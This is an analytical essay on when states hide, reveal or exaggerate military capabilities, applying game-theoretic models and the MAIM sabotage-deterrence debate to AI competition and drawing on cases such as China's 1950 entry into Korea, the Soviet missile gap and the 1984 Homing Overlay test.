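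A rival that makes no show of strength may be weak or may be hiding its strength, so intelligence agencies can learn little from its silence. A state that has deceived its rival also finds it harder to learn from the rival's behavior. If Washington hid an AI capability and Beijing then acted boldly, American officials would tend to assume that Beijing didn't know about the capability, even if Beijing had a secret capability of its own.

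Slantchev also suspects that openness hurts democracies in a crisis, although political scientists often count it as an advantage. Because public debate shows whether a democratic leader means to fight, the leader cannot feign weakness and, in the model, has to run a higher risk of war to get the same terms. The argument is about the will to fight, but it may extend to secret programs, since a government whose AI projects regularly reach the newspapers has fewer chances to look weaker than it is.

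### China's entry into Korea

Slantchev built the model to explain a decision that had puzzled the economist Thomas Schelling. By late September 1950, US-led United Nations forces had broken the North Korean army, and Washington had to decide whether to cross the 38th parallel and unify Korea. China objected in its state media and through a diplomatic channel that the Americans were known to distrust. At one point it indicated that South Korean troops could cross if American troops did not. It did not visibly mobilize its economy or prepare Beijing for air raids, and American officials concluded that China was unlikely to intervene.

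By late November China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, but the American command in the Far East still estimated that it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", against more than 440,000 UN troops. The Chinese soldiers had followed mountain roads and hidden by day with their animals and equipment. Units that had to march in daylight froze whenever an aircraft appeared, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. On November 24 General Douglas MacArthur began an offensive that he hoped would end the war by Christmas. The Chinese counterattack shattered it.

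Schelling thought that an open and early Chinese entry might have persuaded the UN command to stop well short of the Chinese border. By hiding, China gained surprise but gave up any chance of deterring the Americans. Slantchev answers that China could not have shown its army without endangering it. American aircraft might have destroyed the columns on the road, and Washington might have sent a stronger force. China's demand that only American troops stay south of the parallel looks like the modest demand in the model, because it had some chance of success and left the Americans overconfident if it failed.

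The case fits the model well, but it doesn't prove that Mao Zedong reasoned this way. Slantchev concedes that by the time Mao had decided to intervene, China may no longer have been able to deter the United States without open Soviet support. If Mao believed that, he gave up no bargaining power by hiding the march, and the ordinary military value of surprise explains why he hid it. At least one historian has argued that the Chinese leaders wanted the fight, which Slantchev disputes. The American mistake is easier to establish. Officials treated the lack of visible preparation as evidence that China was bluffing.

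### When revealing helps in a crisis

In 2024, Jensen and his colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, took a more favorable view of disclosure. In their formal model, an aggressor and a defender are each unsure how strong the other is. The researchers conclude that a state may gain by revealing a secret capability during a crisis for any of three reasons.

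A state that is much stronger than its rival realizes can reveal a weapon instead of making a riskier show of force. If China surrounded Taiwan with ships and aircraft, for example, the United States might show a new capability rather than attack the blockade, but only if it was confident it had the advantage.

Revealing strength can also reduce risk when the two sides are about equal and the rival's leaders are gambling. Leaders who feel they are losing, perhaps because of a weak economy or a power struggle at home, may take chances they would normally refuse. A surprise demonstration might make them reconsider and give both sides time to negotiate.

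A state can reveal new weapons to compensate for a poor performance in another war. The CSIS paper predicts that Russia will show off more new technology than the United States will, because its army's failures in Ukraine have lowered other countries' opinion of it. The same reasoning can favor hiding when a rival looks weak. In September 2024, social media accounts probably linked to the Chinese Communist Party spread the claim that a Houthi missile fired at Israel had flown past several American destroyers. If such claims make American defenses look weak, Beijing has less need to reveal its own weapons.

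Slantchev and the CSIS paper disagree mainly because they assume different things about what a rival can do once it learns that a state is strong. In Slantchev's model, the rival can arm between the demand and the war. In the CSIS scenarios, the rival mostly recalculates its chances and backs down. The CSIS paper does warn that disclosure may give an adversary time to find a countermeasure, but it treats this as a danger for planners to manage and not as part of the three reasons. This difference matters to the result in the table above. If arming cut the strong state's chance of winning only from 80% to 70%, the rival would not arm, because the benefit of 0.1 would be less than the cost of 0.2, and the strong state would lose nothing by showing its strength.

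Slantchev's model and the CSIS argument also differ in what they assume about the rival's beliefs and rationality. In Slantchev's model, a strong state has to risk war to prove that it is strong. The CSIS argument requires only that the rival notice the new weapon and interpret it correctly, which is reasonable for a missile test that satellites can watch but less so for software. Slantchev's model also assumes a rational rival, whereas the CSIS claim about reducing risk assumes one that is taking reckless chances and will stop when it sees the weapon. A reckless leader might instead attack before the other side can build more of the weapons.

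Whether a state should hide or show an AI capability probably depends on whether the rival can prepare before the crisis ends. This inference from the two models agrees with Green and Long's emphasis on how quickly a rival can respond. If so, a state in a crisis could show a large drone force but should keep quiet about a software flaw. The CSIS report describes its model in words rather than equations, and its Taiwan scenarios are hypothetical, so it offers no direct evidence that disclosure has worked.

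### Secret arming and preventive attack

Slantchev and the CSIS paper consider strength that a state already has. A state may also hide an unfinished project for fear that a rival will attack before it is complete. Fearon traces preventive war to a commitment problem. A rising state could offer concessions to a rival that fears its future strength, but it cannot bind itself to honor the bargain once it is strong, and perfect information would not solve this problem.

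Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, are more hopeful that information can prevent war. They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If rivals can see an investment perfectly, their threat of preventive war deters it, and peace holds. If the investment can escape detection, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its new power as an accomplished fact. Rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

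A rough calculation, which is not Debs and Monteiro's, shows how little evidence a rival might need to justify an attack. Suppose the rival would lose 50 if the state finished a weapon, and 10 by launching a preventive attack that is sure to succeed. The rival then gains by attacking whenever it thinks the chance of a secret program is above 20%. A state without a program is also in danger, because it can't easily prove that it has none. States would arm in secret if rivals never attacked on suspicion, but rivals would always attack if states always did so. Each side therefore has to guess what the other will do, and some attacks will hit states that were not arming.

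In an online appendix, Debs and Monteiro consider separately the case in which the weapon is not worth building. This is the case when the investment costs more than the improvement in the state's prospects in a later war is worth, discounted for the delay. The state then has no reason to arm, and a rival that knows this has little reason to suspect it of arming. Governments that expect advanced AI to decide future wars are unlikely to believe that a competitor considers it not worth the cost.

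AI also falls between the visible and invisible investments in their theory, because satellites can photograph a data center but not what runs inside it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, predicts that a rival's capabilities will become even harder to judge once companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. A rival may therefore know that a state is investing heavily without knowing how close it is to a dangerous capability.

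Data centers also earn money, a difficulty that Debs and Monteiro's argument does not cover. A state under threat can give up a missile program, but it will be very reluctant to give up the computers that run much of its economy. It will probably keep investing in them openly, and a rival cannot tell from the buildings whether their purpose is military.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, considers superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project before letting the rival use such a system to gain permanent dominance. The paper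 calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers MAIM as one of several possible futures, describes sabotage that escalates from cyberattacks and model poisoning (corrupting models so that they malfunction) to the destruction of data centers or the factories that supply their chips. As precedents, the United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's nuclear program, and the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage alone might be enough to make governments restrain their own AI projects.

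The threat of a preventive attack gives a state a strong reason to hide any project it is unwilling to stop. Suppose a finished system is worth 100, and rivals that discover the project have an even chance of wrecking it. A project that everyone knows about is worth 50 on average, while a hidden project with a 20% chance of discovery is worth 90. Secrecy also hampers the project, because the state can't recruit openly or buy chips in the normal way. Even if this reduced the value by a fifth, the hidden project would still be worth 72. These figures are only an illustration, but hiding is the better choice unless discovery is very likely or secrecy hampers the project severely.

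Once the system works, the state may do better to announce it. Sabotage can no longer stop the state from building it, and rivals may be afraid to attack its owner. But the announcement protects the state only if it has copies of the system in places that rivals can't reach, and can already use it for defense or retaliation. A government that announced a breakthrough six months before it had usable weapons from it would invite the attack it had avoided until then. A state that expected a war anyway might stay silent to keep the advantage of surprise, by Slantchev's reasoning. None of this has been tried with AI.

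Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want transparency because hiding would undermine the standoff. A government will restrain its project only if it expects rivals to notice when it doesn't. Rivals also need to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial work, or they may attack the wrong target. The paper therefore recommends transparency into data centers. It also recommends that states make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and that they build AI facilities far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise says that stability depends on each side having enough visibility and enough ability to carry out sabotage.

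Inspections would require each state to open its data centers to the governments threatening to wreck them. A state that trusted its security might refuse and rely on secrecy, but those governments would then see its refusal as evidence of a dangerous project.

### Objections to the sabotage threat

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford rejects MAIM, a plan modeled on nuclear deterrence. In nuclear deterrence, a state promises to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss, but under MAIM it has to act before a rival succeeds. That success might be a training run inside a building that looks the same as it did the month before. If the leading state is only months ahead, its rivals have only months to notice, decide and carry out the sabotage.

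AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the difficulty of observing a rival's AI progress is a bigger problem than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang admit. A state that misses a rival's breakthrough will not act in time, and one that mistakes ordinary progress for a breakthrough may start a needless conflict. Debs and Monteiro expect this kind of attack on weak evidence when states can arm undetected.

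More recent work has not removed this difficulty. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare verifying limits on AI with verifying a nuclear treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, know of no comparable measurement that could detect harmful outcomes from an AI system before they happen. Research into what happens inside neural networks has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. They still call MAIM a prominent example of military AI arms control. That label is generous because MAIM is a standoff that depends on threats, and especially because nobody can yet measure the level of capability that would set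 off an attack.

Espionage may reveal some of what a state hides. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that a state with a few spies in its rival's leading AI project would know a fair amount about the rival's capabilities and plans. A small classified project would probably be harder to penetrate than a large company. The essay also warns that a government may become more frightened, and more willing to attack, once it learns how far ahead its rival is.

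*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025), a reply to critics, restates the original paper's claim that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they saw a rival's AI project as an imminent danger to their survival. On this view, governments cannot choose a world without the threat of sabotage, and should concentrate on making that world more stable. This is a fair answer to the charge that the proposal invents the danger. It does less to answer the objection about visibility, because a state can be highly motivated to stop a project and still fail to find it.

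Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose a race to build AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task, partly because fear of losing could lead to preventive war. That danger is greatest when the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. They also doubt that the winner would gain complete dominance, and rivals who shared that doubt would have less reason to attack. They accept that carefully designed deterrence might help, alongside cooperation, but warn that MAIM could become unstable if covert sabotage stopped working. AI companies and governments are under pressure to protect their models from theft, and the same security would keep saboteurs out. A rival that could no longer secretly damage a training run would have to accept the project or attack it openly.

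## Exaggerating strength: the Soviet missile claims of 1957 to 1961

A state too weak to deter its rival can exaggerate its strength. The Soviet Union did this with its first intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Between 1957 and 1961 many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in these weapons, but in mid-1961 the Soviets had about four launchers and the Americans were ahead. Historians can follow in detail what American officials believed, because the CIA has since declassified its estimates from those years, but they know much less about what Soviet leaders hoped to gain.

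### The bomber display of 1955

The missile scare grew out of an earlier one about bombers. On July 13, 1955, American air attachés at the Aviation Day display in Moscow counted ten Bison jet bombers, then two groups of nine. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they flew. A year later, in their joint National Intelligence Estimate, the American intelligence agencies judged that within four or five years the Soviets might have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the missile gap, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan tells this story.

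The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the attachés had apparently seen the same ten aircraft several times, flying around the reviewing stand in different formations. Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed this theory.

A group of CIA economists worked out the production rate of Bison bombers from the numbers painted on their tails. In photographs taken near the Moscow factory, they found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built the bombers in batches of five, not ten, and was producing about half as many as the Air Force thought. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small, but the economists were right.

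It is unclear whether the display was part of a plan. Mihalka (1982), in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, notes that Soviet leaders said little about their bombers before or after it. They even tried to correct the impression in 1956, when General Nathan Twining, the US Air Force chief of staff, visited. His hosts flew only seven heavy bombers and showed him an outdated engine factory. Marshal Zhukov, the defense minister, told the Americans that his country did not want to boast about offensive weapons. Mihalka concludes that the display did not reflect overall Soviet policy but taught the Soviets how much a demonstration could achieve.

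### A real missile and an imaginary arsenal

The missile bluff began with a real success. On August 26, 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, and two days later an American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch site. On October 4 the Soviets put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Americans therefore had good reason to believe that Soviet engineers were ahead. Mihalka quotes Ladislav Bittman, who once worked in Czechoslovakia's disinformation service, as saying that an experienced enemy will believe false information only if much of what surrounds it is true.

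The missile, which Americans called the SS-6, was a good rocket but impractical as a weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds and needed a huge amount of support equipment. Crews could not keep it fueled for long because the fuel had to stay extremely cold. American intelligence later concluded that the Soviets had decided sometime in 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better design. Outsiders, unaware of this decision, saw the tests continue and expected deployment to follow.

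The claims grew bolder after the decision. After Sputnik, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said that his country had all the rockets it needed. In November 1958 he began to say that ICBMs were in production. On February 5, 1959, he announced that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and at the same congress his defense minister thanked the people who had supplied them to the armed forces. By that November he claimed a stockpile large enough to wipe out any likely attacker. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, he also said that Soviet factories "were turning out missiles like sausages".

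None of these claims included a number. When Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, gave estimates of the Soviet force, a Soviet commentary mocked him for trying to count it: "How many rockets do we have? Enough!" A precise claim would have given American analysts something to check, but "enough" could mean four missiles or 400. At first Soviet leaders claimed only to be no weaker than the United States.

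Secrecy made the claims believable. Foreigners could not travel in most of the Soviet Union, and the secret police watched the few citizens who met them. For most of the 1950s, Western agencies had no spies with access to the missile programs. They could track missile tests by radar and by intercepting the missiles' radio signals, but could not see most of the factories or possible launch sites. Americans could therefore confirm that the missile flew, but could not check the Soviets' exaggerated claims about how many they had. If foreign inspectors or satellites had been able to count launchers in 1959, Khrushchev's speeches would have had little effect.

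Soviet leaders also gave the Americans a reason to distrust their own searches. Khrushchev and Marshal Malinovsky, the defense minister, both said that missile sites were easy to hide, and Malinovsky added that a missile needed no large airfield. An analyst who believed this could look for launchers, find none and still think there were many. The Soviets do not seem to have built dummy missiles to support the story, although their military manuals recommended dummies. Mihalka suggests that they may not have known how much the U-2 could see, or that those making the claims never coordinated with those who could have built the dummies.

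### What American analysts believed

The estimates for mid-1961 fell steadily but stayed far too high until that September. The figures below come mainly from a 1968 paper by the CIA analyst Howard Stoertz, preserved in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), and from the agency's internal history in Bird and Bird's collection.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force expected by mid-1961 |
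|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles, some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers |
| August 1960 | About 50 (Army and Navy) to about 200 (Air Force), with the CIA in between |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers, "a few" according to the Army and Navy, at least 120 according to the Air Force |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |
| Later analysis | 4 launchers |

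Accounts of the first estimate differ. Kaplan describes a November 1957 version that projected 500 missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if the Soviets rushed. The final count is also slightly uncertain. The CIA history gives four launchers for both mid-1960 and mid-1961, while the Arms Control Association says the Soviets had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960. By either count, the February 1960 projection was at least 35 times too high.

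Khrushchev's words did affect the analysts. In June 1959 two of the CIA's leading missile specialists, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, wrote a paper that accepted his claim of mass production as fact. Inlow had done the same in a memorandum for the White House that January, when Khrushchev had been talking about production for only two months. In January 1960 the CIA (1960) compiled Khrushchev's statements on war since 1957, treated them as evidence of how he saw the balance of power, and found that he had grown more confident. This was a reasonable way to study his mood, but a leader who is bluffing will also sound confident.

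### Two errors

The first error was to treat what the Soviets could build as what they probably would build. Analysts estimated the floor space of missile factories, assumed workers would use the space efficiently and get faster with practice, and added a second factory once the first reached its limit. This method gave the most missiles the Soviets could produce, but the public compared that figure with the number the United States planned to have. People can easily make the same mistake with claims about rivals' AI today.

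In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that intelligence estimates now described what the Soviets would probably do, rather than the most they could do. Senators suspected a trick to make the gap disappear. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a joint hearing that month, asked why the method had changed. Dulles answered that the lower numbers also came from new evidence. The new estimate was still far too high. Analysts had stopped assuming that the Soviets would build missiles as fast as possible, but they still assumed that the Soviets wanted hundreds of them soon.

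The estimators' other error was to give too little weight to what they did not find. Stoertz wrote that they had decided a lack of firm evidence of deployment could not mean a lack of deployment. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 places where the Soviets might have put ICBMs. It confirmed one, the test site at Tyuratam, and rated four others as possible and none as probable. Inlow calculated that a force of the expected size would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Nobody had found signs of activity on that scale.

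A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much finding no launch sites should have changed analysts' estimates. Suppose they thought a force with 15 launch sites and a force with one were equally likely, had photographed 30% of the territory where sites might be, and would recognize a site in a photograph half the time. They would then have a 15% chance of spotting any given site, so they would miss all 15 about 9% of the time and a single site 85% of the time. After finding nothing, they should have lowered the chance of the larger force from 50% to about 9%.

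The calculation is valid only if the photographs covered a fair sample of the likely sites, and they did not. By early 1960 no U-2 had reached Plesetsk in northern Russia, where the Soviets were deploying the SS-6. President Eisenhower had also stopped the flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. When a U-2 set out in May 1960 to photograph Plesetsk and other suspected sites, the Soviets shot it down. The analysts' caution was therefore more reasonable than it looks in hindsight, though it doesn't justify their numbers.

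The lack of tests was stronger evidence, because the Americans believed they could detect almost every successful launch. By August 1958 they had seen only six ICBM tests. Colonel Thomas Lanphier of Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, knew that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was reliable, and he concluded that the CIA must be missing Soviet tests. Over the next months Dulles and his staff concluded instead that the estimate of the Soviet force must be wrong. A panel of outside experts similarly judged in August 1959 that the Soviets were not in a hurry, because it had expected 20 to 30 more tests since its previous meeting and learned of only 15.

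Some officials assumed that the Soviets were hiding the missing launchers. According to Kaplan, intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, gave briefings that placed missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Under this assumption, nothing could count as evidence of a small force, because officials could treat any building in a photograph as a hiding place.

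Analysts also felt they had to produce a number. In a briefing note from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the estimates, called the evidence on deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no figures. But the ICBM was the one threat the United States could not stop, and military planners needed something to plan against.

British analysts estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately than American analysts did, using very similar material and perhaps the same material. This was mainly because they started from different assumptions about Soviet intentions. But for most of the period they were relatively poor at judging the shorter-range Soviet missiles that could reach Britain. Their success with ICBMs therefore shows that the evidence did not force anyone to believe in a large gap, but not that their method was better in general.

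### How the bluff collapsed

In August 1960 an American satellite in the secret Corona program returned film from orbit. That one mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights over it. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but they covered far more ground. The Americans had lacked that coverage, and they needed it because analysts could not show that there were hardly any missile launchers without photographs of almost everywhere they could be.

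The second source was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the United States and Britain. In the spring of 1961 he told American and British officers that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted the world to think he had a huge ICBM program when he had practically none, but warned that the Soviets would have many missiles in time. His word alone did not settle the matter, and the June 1961 estimate still allowed for 50 to 100 launchers. During the summer, satellite photographs showed that many suspected sites were either not missile sites or in the early stages of construction. The September 21 estimate cut the figure to between 10 and 25. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to spread alarm about the missile gap, published the estimate's main finding.

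American secrecy about intelligence, along with Khrushchev's secrecy about his missiles, helped the Soviet bluff last as long as it did. Eisenhower doubted the missile gap because the earlier bomber gap had proved false and because he had seen the U-2 photographs, but he would not tell Congress about the flights. When Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Air Force secretary, warned him in 1958 that the CIA was misleading him, Eisenhower could reply only that Symington's sources did not know everything. After 1958, many strategists at RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, saw only the Air Force's figures and did not know that other agencies had lower ones.

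### The Gilpatric speech

On October 21, 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, publicly challenged the Soviet claims in a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts. Gilpatric said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers, many more medium ones, and tens of thousands of vehicles that could deliver nuclear weapons, including battlefield ones. Even after a surprise attack, he said, American forces could do at least as much damage as the Soviets could by striking first. According to Realtime1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman Anyone Who Attacks U.S. Will Be Destroyed*, he added that the Iron Curtain was not solid enough to make Americans accept "at face value, the Kremlin boasts".

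Gilpatric's disclosure was selective. He revealed what Washington had concluded but did not mention the satellites or Penkovsky, so the Soviets learned that their bluff had failed without learning exactly how. His figures for American bombers also helped, because Soviet intelligence could partly check them for itself.

Gilpatric gave two purposes for the speech in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), an interview from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting. The administration wanted to convince the Soviets that it would stand firm over Berlin, where Khrushchev was threatening Western access. It also wanted its European allies to strengthen their conventional forces, so that NATO would not have to choose between nuclear war and retreat in a small conflict. President Kennedy read the speech beforehand, his national security adviser wrote parts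 of it, and the secretary of state made changes. In another interview, with the broadcaster WGBH, Gilpatric said the administration also did not want Khrushchev to think it felt weak after the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs.

He recalled that the speech made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defense ministers easier. Its effect on Berlin is harder to establish. The speech cannot explain why Khrushchev withdrew his end-of-year deadline for a settlement, because he did so four days before Gilpatric spoke. A week after the speech, American and Soviet tanks faced each other in the city. Soviet leaders did change how they talked about missiles. In January 1962 Malinovsky said that the two sides were equal and that Kennedy had admitted it.

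### The disputed link to Cuba

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, which set off the missile crisis that October. Mihalka directly connects this move to the failed bluff. The Soviets had no satisfactory ICBM in production, but their good shorter-range missiles could reach the United States from Cuba. Khrushchev could therefore quickly obtain some of the power he had only claimed to have. A CIA study likewise describes the Cuban plan as an alternative to a crash ICBM program.

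Khrushchev later said his main reason for putting missiles in Cuba was to protect it from another American invasion, although he also wrote that they would have evened up the balance of power. The two motives are compatible, and both were strong by the spring of 1962. It is harder to judge how much Gilpatric's speech mattered. Khrushchev had always known how few ICBMs he had, but the speech showed him that the Americans knew too and were willing to say so. If he had been relying on their ignorance, this plausibly gave him a reason to back his claims with real missiles. He would have had much the same reason, though, if Washington had kept quiet but stopped giving way to his threats.

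From 1957 Khrushchev had boasted about missiles that did not exist, but in 1962 he secretly sent real ones to Cuba and denied it. That September the Soviet news agency used the old exaggeration as a cover story, announcing that Soviet rockets were so powerful that there was no need to place any outside the Soviet Union. American U-2s found the missiles the following month, in the open and laid out in the same pattern as at sites in the Soviet Union.

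### Whether the bluff paid

Khrushchev once explained the exaggeration to his son Sergei by saying that the number of missiles did not matter much and that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power." By this standard the bluff worked for about four years, because many Americans did believe in Soviet power, and Khrushchev gave up very little to achieve this. The bluff may also have given him time to skip the SS-6 and build better missiles. The Soviets had 38 ICBM launchers by mid-1962 and 91 a year later.

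It is less clear that the belief gained Khrushchev anything else. He may have wanted to deter an American attack, and none came, but there is no sign that the United States would have attacked a Soviet Union it knew to be weaker. He also won few concessions. His first campaign to force the Western powers out of Berlin coincided with the boldest missile claims, but according to the CIA history it "withered away" in 1959 when NATO stayed united. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965), the study on which Mihalka relies most, examines the difference between what Soviet leaders threatened to do and what they could do. This difference limited Khrushchev even while people believed him. He could not safely act on a threat he had no means to carry out, and each time he let a deadline pass, his next threat was less credible.

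The exaggeration hurt the Soviet Union mainly through the American response. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at the same time. It spread its bombers among more bases, kept some of them in the air and put missiles in submarines, where a surprise attack could not destroy them. Mihalka argues that Khrushchev's bragging left the Soviet Union embarrassed and facing a stronger opponent. The Soviets then had to build missiles in large numbers, and by 1970 they had more than 1,400 ICBM launchers.

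Mihalka probably blames the bragging for too much. Sputnik and the missile test were real, and they would have alarmed Americans without any speeches. The Kennedy administration also kept building missiles after it knew that the gap did not exist. Gilpatric remembered that the Air Force first asked for several thousand of the new Minuteman missiles, then for 2,000, and that he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara finally recommended 1,000. Khrushchev's claims had helped create the political demand for these weapons, but the demand continued after officials learned there was no gap.

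Roughly, exaggeration benefits a state if what it gains from being feared before exposure outweighs the harm from its rival's response and its own lost credibility afterwards. A rival may take years to respond with new weapons, but those weapons then last for decades. Exaggeration is therefore most attractive to a leader who needs to be feared only for a short time, such as during one crisis or until a real weapon is ready. Khrushchev tried to sustain the exaggeration for years against a richer rival that was spending heavily on surveillance of the Soviet Union. The general argument is inferred from this single case, which cannot establish a rule.

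### Later Soviet claims

Mihalka finds that, up to 1981, the Soviets pretended to be strong when they were weak and merely equal when they were strong. In 1962 Khrushchev claimed that his antimissile missile could hit "a fly in outer space". The Soviets later paraded missiles of this kind, and from 1965 they described mobile ICBMs that no satellite could locate, though they never seem to have deployed the one they described. Once they had caught up in numbers, around the time of the first arms control talks, they began to say that they wanted only parity. In Mihalka's view, Leonid Brezhnev, who succeeded Khrushchev, had learned that boasting made the Americans build more.

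The claims about missile defense also harmed the Soviet Union. For years, American analysts could not tell whether one system in the northwest of the country was meant to stop aircraft or missiles. Mihalka believes that this confusion encouraged the United States to develop missiles with several warheads each, which could overwhelm a defense.

His evidence for a single long-running plan is weak. He concedes that almost nothing directly connects the Soviet deployments and statements to a program of deception, and he infers the intention from the mismatch between what the Soviets said and what they deployed. Some of the claims may have been honest predictions about weapons that then failed. He was also writing in the early 1980s, when Americans were arguing fiercely about whether the Soviets had cheated in arms control, and he suspected that they had. The pattern is still a useful warning,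 because it implies that a state can mislead as much by understating its strength as by exaggerating it.

### Whether Americans deceived themselves

Kaplan's account, however, supports the view that Washington did more than Moscow to create the missile gap. When the tail numbers discredited the estimate of 500 Soviet bombers, the Air Force kept the figure and applied it to Soviet ICBMs instead. The figure had come from American studies of how many bombers the Soviets would need to attack the United States, so it reflected an assumption about Soviet aims more than anything seen in the Soviet Union.

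Many Americans gained from high estimates of the Soviet missile force. A large Soviet force justified a large American one, and the Air Force would receive most of the money. Convair stood to sell more missiles. Symington wanted to be president, and Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against Eisenhower's party in the 1960 election. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for funds, gave the lowest estimates using the same evidence. Their estimates turned out to be closest to the truth, though perhaps partly by luck, since the head of naval intelligence had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb.

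The timing also suggests that Khrushchev's claims were not the main cause of the high estimates. The highest estimate dates from late 1957, a year before he first claimed to be producing ICBMs, and the estimates fell as his claims became more specific. His claims may have slowed the decline, since the CIA accepted the one about mass production.

Mihalka thinks Americans are too ready to say they fooled themselves. He argues that this excuses the deceiver, and that one of the easiest ways to deceive people is to strengthen what they already believe. Stoertz took a middle position. He wrote that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. He blamed the shock of the Soviet successes and the public's habit of comparing estimates of the Soviet force with American plans. Stoertz worked for the CIA and had helped with the original estimates, so he had some reason to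 put some of the blame elsewhere.

The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Khrushchev boasted about missiles in a closed country, and the Air Force, the Democrats and the arms industry put a figure on his claims and gave them an audience. Both depended on Soviet secrecy. Without it, the Air Force could not have defended its numbers against a simple count of launchers, and Khrushchev could not have made his claims at all. The speeches were the least necessary part, so a state that hides its weapons after one impressive test may get much of the same effect without lying.

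### German aircraft in 1938

An exaggeration that has to last only a few weeks is easier to maintain. In August 1938, as Hitler prepared to threaten Czechoslovakia, the Germans invited General Joseph Vuillemin, the head of the French air force, to inspect the Luftwaffe, and showed him factories and airfields. By the usual account, a prototype of a very fast new fighter, the Heinkel He 100, flew past him while his hosts discussed in his hearing the production lines supposedly building it. Germany had only a few prototypes and never adopted the aircraft as a standard fighter. Vuillemin told the French ambassador that in a war his own air force would last about two weeks.

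At Munich the following month, France and Britain agreed to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Fear of German bombing was one of their reasons, so the display may have helped. But Vuillemin already had a low opinion of his own air force, and he was right that most of its aircraft were out of date. The Germans exaggerated a real advantage to a man ready to believe it. Exaggeration also carried a longer-term risk. Mihalka describes how inflated figures for the German air force in British newspapers increased the pressure on Britain to rearm. The Germans then changed their story and suggested they would build only as fast as the British.

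### The American missile defense test of 1984

Democracies have planned similar tricks. In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the US Army tried to destroy a dummy warhead in space by steering an interceptor into it. The Defense Department secretly planned a deception for the early tests in 1983. If the interceptor passed close to the target but missed, an explosive charge would blow up the target so that Soviet sensors would record a hit. The planners hoped to influence Soviet military spending and arms negotiations by making American missile defense look better than it was.

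The deception could work only if the interceptor narrowly missed the target, and in the first two tests it passed too far away. The third test also failed. On June 10, 1984, the interceptor hit its target. In 1993, former officials told The New York Times that the Army had rigged this success and had deceived Congress as well as Moscow. The General Accounting Office, which investigates government programs for Congress, reviewed the records and reported in 1994 that the Defense Department had dropped the deception plan before the successful test. It found no evidence that anyone had faked the hit, but it did find that the Army had made the target easier to detect by heating it and turning it side-on to the interceptor's sensor.

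The plan could have worked only if outsiders saw the explosion and did not learn how far the interceptor had missed. Khrushchev also relied on outsiders seeing an event without knowing a detail behind it. But a faked hit would also have misled the members of Congress who voted on money for missile defense, unless the department told them and trusted them to keep the secret. When the story came out in 1993, the plan's existence was enough to make people doubt a test that the investigators considered real.

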